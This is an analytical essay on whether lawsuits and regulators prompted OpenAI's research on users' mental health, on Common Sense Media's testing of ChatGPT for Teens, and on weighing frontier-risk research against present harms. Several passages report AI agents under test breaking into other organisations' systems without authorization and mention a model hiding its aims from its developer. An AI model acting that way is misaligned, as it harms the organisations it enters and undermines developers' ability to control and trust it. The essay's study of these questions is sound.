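The Raine lawsuit could hardly have prompted OpenAI's research with MIT, which came out five months earlier. The research came out five months after Garcia's suit, but her suit concerned another company's product, and five months would have been little time to design, run and analyse a month-long trial in response.

Anthropic did not receive one of the FTC's 2025 orders. It published its study of emotional conversations in June 2025, before the orders went out, and its study of distorted beliefs four months after them. The orders may still have affected the seven companies that received them, but a developer can evidently do this kind of research without receiving one.

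Product changes followed the Raine suit much more closely. In early September OpenAI promised that within a month parents would be able to link their accounts to their children's. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (J, 2025) counted three OpenAI posts on teen safety in two weeks. OpenAI released the controls at the end of the month and said it was responding to growing pressure over child safety, according to *ChatGPT rolls out parental controls* (News, 2025). That statement is unusually direct evidence that pressure led to a change, though the change was a product feature rather than a study.

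The suit also seems to have prompted OpenAI to disclose a fault it already knew about. AFP's *US regulator probes AI chatbots over child safety concerns* (2025) reports that soon after the suit, OpenAI said it had noticed that in long conversations ChatGPT no longer consistently suggested a mental health service to users who mentioned suicidal thoughts. It is unclear how long OpenAI had known about this before disclosing it.

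It is harder to tell whether outside pressure led to the distress estimates of October 2025. OpenAI published them two months after the Raines sued and less than seven weeks after the FTC asked how the company monitored harm. But OpenAI had built classifiers for emotional use by March, and in May it said it was working on emotional reliance. A simple explanation that fits these dates is that the lawsuit and the FTC's questions sped up work OpenAI had already started, or persuaded the company to publish it.

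Timing can't show whether legal or political pressure prompted a study, partly because such pressure was so frequent. The table lists ten events in the 59 weeks from the Raine suit to the states' suits of October 2026. If events occurred at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the four weeks before any given date would be 1 − e^(−4 × 10/59), or about 49%. About half of all studies would therefore appear in the four weeks after a legal or political event even if the two were unrelated.

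Research and lawsuits can also have the same cause. GPT-4o's behaviour in 2025 gave families a reason to sue and OpenAI a reason to investigate. A company may start a study because it expects a lawsuit, so a study that comes before a lawsuit may still be a response to legal pressure. A dated research proposal that gave the reasons for a study would be much better evidence of what prompted it than the study's publication date.

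### When research becomes evidence

Meta's experience suggested that a company's own research could be used against it in court, and the same has begun to happen with OpenAI's disclosures. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite the company's admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI disclosed the attack in the summer, and the states were citing it by October.

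Information a company gives to others may not stay private either. Six days after the order on Garcia's settlement, a lawyer at her firm asked the FTC for its communications with AI companies and its staff's assessments of the risk to children, according to Law Street Media. The FTC can withhold confidential business information, so the request may not produce much. The agency also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). A developer might therefore hesitate to share a worrying result with an outside evaluator.

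But doing less research would not have protected OpenAI from these lawsuits, because the states also accuse it of testing its models too little before release and failing to address dangers that whistleblowers had pointed out.

OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o by October 2026, according to Digital Trends, and was still publishing results on mental health. It said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

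But a result like that helps a company in court. The March 2025 research linked heavier use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence. Since the Raine suit, OpenAI's main publications on distress have estimated how many users are at risk and reported how much its models' responses have improved. A cautious lawyer would prefer the later publications. But a company trying to fix a problem it had found would also publish them, so the change does not prove that lawsuits deterred any research. The cases may eventually provide better evidence, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents about any studies that OpenAI considered and dropped.

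### What OpenAI built for teenagers

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is a good test of whether pressure produces research or only features. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings, rather than a separate model, that ChatGPT applies when a user is, or seems to be, between 13 and 17. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or starts new conversations in a tutoring mode. Teenagers are supposed to get a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

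OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes these features at length and has a short passage on research. The company says it has added tests for users under 18 to its system cards, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. These tests add to its published research, but they measure how a model answers difficult prompts, not what happens to teenagers who use it.

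On 7 October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that did the testing, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the testers ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

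| What the reply to these 201 prompts included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is larger, and most of it came from prompts about depression, mood, mania and psychosis. For depression prompts, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be responsible. It did not measure how often its raters agreed.

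The clinicians found many of the later replies medically sound, and some better than before. ChatGPT refused to give a calorie limit to a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, and it reliably refused sexual roleplay. But only 13% of its replies to the 201 prompts contained a question after the launch, down from nearly all before it. Asking a question such as "Are you safe right now?" can reveal an emergency that the first message did not.

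ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that did not call for one. If it does the same with real users, those replies could raise the number of crisis referrals a company reports under SB 243 without helping anyone in crisis.

### The dispute over parental alerts

The testers also created more than a dozen accounts for invented teenagers, linked them to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this to its help page.

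Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it did not say how many. It concluded that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations, because only accounts with such a history produced alerts. Those accounts had probably also been linked for longer, so OpenAI's explanation could account for part of the pattern. Half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders, and their conversations about it could not have triggered alerts before 10 September, when OpenAI turned them on for that subject.

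A three-hour delay can't explain everything, though. On one account used after the launch, testers sent 251 prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource, and only two alerts arrived. Some of those prompts may not have justified contacting a parent, but the alerts didn't repeat as conversations about suicide and eating disorders continued. OpenAI's objection also doesn't explain the missing hotline referrals, which don't depend on a linked account.

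The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT never alerted them after he asked it about ending his life in March 2026. He died 23 days later, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI had launched parental alerts six months earlier, but even a perfectly reliable alert would reach only parents who had linked their accounts to their child's. OpenAI could publish how many teenagers that leaves unprotected. A court has yet to test the family's claims.

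### Teenagers and the missing research

On the day Common Sense Media published its rating, OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI had already seen a draft of the assessment, so it may have timed the release as a response, but the figures are useful either way.

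OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager paused or left within five minutes. That shows very little without a comparison, because if 45% of such conversations would have stopped in that time anyway, the reminder had almost no effect. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly delaying the reminder for some users. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that more than 80% of teenagers who stayed for over three hours made at least one request related to learning, but a single homework question would be enough to count.

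OpenAI already compares replies on teenagers' accounts. While a Common Sense tester was simulating a psychotic crisis, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a prompt to choose which of two replies from a new version they preferred.

Lawsuits and regulators have focused heavily on teenagers since 2024, yet both studies that OpenAI published with MIT excluded people who said they were under 18. Research on minors needs more safeguards, including parental consent, but OpenAI has published less evidence of this kind about teenagers than about adults.

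OpenAI has promised three years of support to the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. In late 2025, before OpenAI announced its support, the lab surveyed nearly 2,850 teenagers about chatbots, as reported in *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*. If OpenAI also shared usage records with families' consent, researchers could follow the same teenagers for a year and see whether their use of ChatGPT changed before or after their friendships, sleep and mood did.

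## Future risks against present harms as research priorities

A study that follows teenagers for a year needs staff, money and computing time that a developer could instead use to study the risk that a future model escapes human control. People who work on that risk often argue that it deserves the resources more. Their critics answer that this reasoning has already drawn too many resources away from people whom AI harms today.

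### The case for studying frontier risk

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky called the subject an outstanding opportunity for a charitable funder. He was writing for the organization now called Coefficient Giving, which looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable (extra work would achieve something). He rated AI risk as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

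A career-advice organization later made these criteria more exact. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the *scale* of a problem as the good that solving it would do. *Solvability* is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled their effort, and *neglectedness* is the percentage by which one more person would increase that effort. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person would do:

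(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % more effort) × (% more effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

Suppose solving a problem is worth *V*, *N* people already work on it, and doubling their effort would solve a share *s* of it. Adding one more person is then worth about *V* × *s* / *N*.

The number of people already working on a problem matters because they take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that a problem with ten times the resources is about ten times harder to make progress on. That would follow if each doubling of the workforce solved the same share of the problem, so that going from 10 people to 20 achieved as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. To account for research that is worth nothing until it is complete, the framework treats a 10% chance of fully solving a problem like a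 guaranteed 10% reduction in it.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* ranks the danger among the most pressing problems in the world, while conceding that the evidence for it is "far from definitive". The argument relies heavily on scale, which 80,000 Hours judges mainly by what matters to future generations. Its scoring table gives cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% the same score as curing cancer. 80,000 Hours warns that such comparisons are extremely uncertain and depend on a person's values.

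### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI catastrophe in the next ten years would kill 100 million people, who would each lose 40 healthy years, for a total of 4 billion years. Suppose also that 2,000 researchers work on preventing it, and that doubling their number would remove 1% of the risk. Finally, suppose that users will lose 1 million healthy years to chatbot dependence over the same ten years, that 200 researchers work on that problem, and that doubling their number would prevent 20% of the harm.

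One more researcher on dependence saves 1,000,000 × 0.2 / 200, or 1,000 healthy years. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, one more researcher on frontier risk saves *p* × 4,000,000,000 × 0.01 / 2,000, or 20,000*p* healthy years.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Healthy years saved by one more frontier-risk researcher | Healthy years saved by one more dependence researcher |
|---|---|---|
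| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Two people who agree on everything about chatbots could still rank research on future risks and present harms in opposite orders if one thinks the catastrophe has a 1% chance and the other thinks 10%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people instead of 100 million, the break-even probability falls from 5% to about 0.06%, and anyone who also counts future generations will put it lower still.

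*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI leads to outcomes such as extinction at 5%. If the chance is 5% and 8 billion people would die, the frontier-risk researcher in the example saves 80 times as many healthy years as the other researcher. But the solvability estimate, that doubling the workforce would remove 1% of the risk, is also a guess. If doubling it removed only 0.01%, the advantage would disappear. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, but people argue about it much less than about the probability of catastrophe.

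The result also depends on how the problem is defined, and anyone who wants to call a subject neglected can usually find a definition that supports the claim. If teenagers suffer half of the harm from dependence but only 20 of the 200 researchers study them, one more researcher on teenagers saves 5,000 healthy years rather than 1,000, assuming that doubling the effort still prevents a fifth of the harm. Frontier-risk researchers can likewise make their field look more neglected by counting only the people who work on controlling AI systems that may resist control.

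### The distraction critique

The worry that fear of future AI diverts resources is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. The worry became much more prominent in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

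*Nature* responded with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a week later the *Washington Post* called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms people can already document, and that this suits technology companies.

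Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro go further in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that political influence and money have made AI safety the dominant way to judge AI, at the expense of research on discrimination. They also argue that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people. They quote Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true but does little to settle research priorities, because it concerns how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is or whether another researcher would reduce the risk.

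The critique combines claims about public attention, money, law and researchers' time. These claims need separate evidence because people can worry about both future risks and present harms, but time spent researching one is not available for the other.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was, and how much it would matter.

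Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. They rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

The one contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which chance could easily explain. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore a fairer summary than the paper's title.

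The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as refuting the whole critique and concludes that the claim "simply is not true". The study can't support that conclusion. Its main measures are separate ratings, so someone can rate bias and extinction as equally serious without having to choose between them. Five news items are also much less than the years of coverage the critics have in mind. Above all, the participants were members of the public who didn't have to decide whether ten researchers should test a model for deception or study its lonely users.

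Campaigners who want stricter AI rules may have reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of them work for campaigning organizations, which know the subject well but have a stake in it.

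### Money, law and researchers' time

Karnofsky's post supports the critics' claim about money less than it might seem to. He announced a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on the funder's other causes, but added that this did not necessarily mean more funding. Even a larger grant takes money from research on present AI harms only if the funder would otherwise have spent it on that research. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might instead have funded work on pandemics.

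The claim about law is harder to support. Silva and Oduro point to recent laws on frontier AI in California and New York, but California enacted its law on companion chatbots within weeks of its frontier law, and New York has also passed both kinds. Legislators worried about AI can evidently address both issues. An agency has limited staff, though, so the FTC's newer inquiry, which concentrates on safety incidents, could leave it less time for companion chatbots.

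The best evidence on how researchers divide their time comes from conference papers. Silva and Oduro found that papers on safety, narrowly defined, grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share of ethics papers, which should have fallen if safety had displaced ethics, stayed between about 5% and 7% across all ten conferences, and their number almost quadrupled, to 1,213. Ethics did lose some ground at the main technical conferences, and it might have grown faster had safety not become so popular. Still, it seems more likely that the field is adding safety researchers than that its ethicists are switching to safety.

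AI safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% if the researchers' labels were assigned at random.

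This gap is real but modest. About half of the authors in the network had papers with keywords from both fields, so the groups are less closed than the 83% suggests. Roytburg and Miller stress that few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 86% when they shuffled the labels at random, so nearly all of this concentration comes from how academic collaboration generally works.

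The separation between the two fields also doesn't show that research on future risks displaces research on present harms. An expert on the inner workings of models can't easily switch to running a trial on loneliness, so ending her work would not produce the trial. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from the other side that ethics research often gives engineers recommendations too vague to build into a model. If that is right, some of the imbalance reflects how hard the problems are to work on, and not only misplaced priorities.

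Inside a company, a focus on future risks is more likely to distract from present harms through rules about which tests count. Silva and Oduro argue that safety frameworks determine which evaluations get built and therefore which research gets funded. Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, but Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. Under NVIDIA's framework, an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the framework of Cohere, another AI developer, covers harm in ordinary use.

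OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update gives this argument some support, because the company had a more rigorous process for the risks it tracked than for general behaviour. Google DeepMind's work on manipulation is evidence against it, because the company had both a frontier-risk threshold for manipulation and a large study of its effects on people. Companies can use a risk framework to direct staff towards a present harm if they include that harm in the framework.

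### What a seller owes its users

Both sides tend to assume that a company should study whatever society neglects. Critics say developers should research dependence because hardly anyone does, and Karnofsky recommended AI risk partly because so few people worked on it. But he called it an opportunity "for someone in our position", meaning a funder with money to give away and no product on the market, and 80,000 Hours wrote its formula to help people choose careers. A company that sells a chatbot to a billion people is in a different position, because its product already ties it to its users' problems.

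An oil company might rightly believe that its carbon capture research does more good per dollar than inspecting its pipelines. It would still have a duty to inspect them because it built them, and other people's interest in leaks wouldn't reduce that duty.

Under the formula, by contrast, the company would not have this duty. Suppose universities hired 1,800 more researchers to study dependence, raising the total from 200 to 2,000. In the example, the value of one more researcher would fall from 1,000 healthy years to 100, and a developer that followed the formula would move its staff elsewhere. But the 2,000 researchers would still lack the developer's conversation logs and couldn't randomly assign ChatGPT's users to different versions of the product.

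80,000 Hours says neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Universities have a good reason to neglect research on harms from AI products, because they lack the data, but a developer has data on its own product. The 80,000 Hours framework also includes personal fit, and a developer is unusually well suited to studying its own product.

Diminishing returns are also less certain inside a company. 80,000 Hours notes that returns can increase within organizations, or when fewer than 100 people work on an issue. The first person a developer assigns to study dependence may spend months getting permission to use the logs and building a classifier. A fifth person can use that work to start measuring harm immediately. Adding one person to a neglected subject could therefore achieve almost nothing, even if a team of ten would be well worth the money.

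Someone convinced that catastrophe is likely could object that a duty to users shouldn't outweigh a chance to save millions of lives. That objection would be stronger if developers had a fixed safety budget. If each person cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), a team of 50 would cost 0.1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI could fund that team from its spending on new features or advertising sales, without cutting frontier research. Experienced researchers, computing power and managers' time are harder to expand, but product and sales teams compete for those too.

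A company's duty to study the harms of its products also applies to frontier risk, because a company that builds a dangerous model owes the public research on the danger. This duty doesn't require a developer to put present harms first or to divide its researchers in a particular way. But excellent work on loss of control can't excuse a company from finding out whether its current product makes people ill.

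### How hypothetical is the danger now?

The *Washington Post*'s phrase "purely hypothetical" was a defensible description of extinction from AI in 2023, and it still is, since nothing of the kind has happened. The phrase no longer fits the broader worry that AI systems will act outside the limits their developers set, because in 2026 agents that leading developers were testing entered other organizations' computer systems without authorization.

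How much the incidents should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose someone had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and thought the incidents three times as likely in the dangerous world. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 2:98 to 6:98, or about 5.8%, which is enough to move frontier risk ahead of dependence in the invented example. If they thought the incidents only 1.5 times as likely, the probability would rise to about 3% and the ranking would stay the same. The smaller update is also reasonable, because a badly specified task can lead an agent to break into a system without seeking power.

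The incidents also blur the distinction between present harms and future risks. An organization whose systems an agent entered has already been harmed, but the agent was still being tested, so the harm didn't come from a product on sale. Frontier-risk researchers can cite the incidents as a warning, and their critics can cite them as a developer's failure to contain its own system, but both would want to know why the developer's controls didn't work.

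### Research that serves both aims

Monitoring is the clearest example of work that both sides should want. A system that looks for users becoming dependent on a chatbot needs usable logs, detectors with known error rates, and staff who can act on an alert, and so does one that looks for an agent leaving its test environment. Research on sycophancy is also useful to both sides because it can help protect users and improve the training of more capable models.

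Roytburg and Miller suggest other combinations. Techniques for examining a model's internal workings could help auditors find out why it treats two groups differently. A shared benchmark could require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly, so developers couldn't improve one result by sacrificing the other unnoticed.

But combined work sometimes does less good than specializing. Suppose a researcher on monitoring does 60% as much for each aim as a specialist would. If the catastrophe in the example has a 5% chance of happening, she saves 0.6 × (1,000 + 1,000), or 1,200 healthy years, compared with 1,000 for either specialist. At 1% she saves 720, so a specialist in dependence would do more good, and at 10% a specialist in frontier risk would. Shared projects are most useful to people who think the two problems are about equally pressing, or who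 don't know which is worse.

Some questions need separate studies. A month-long trial can measure whether people see less of their friends, but it won't reveal whether a model is hiding its aims from its developer.

Safety measures can also harm users. Silva and Oduro cite studies that found toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training harmed users, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers published this work at conferences as ethics research, although it concerned the side effects of safety techniques. A developer that keeps its safety and ethics staff apart could ship a filter that passes its safety tests but still flags a user's ordinary speech as abuse.
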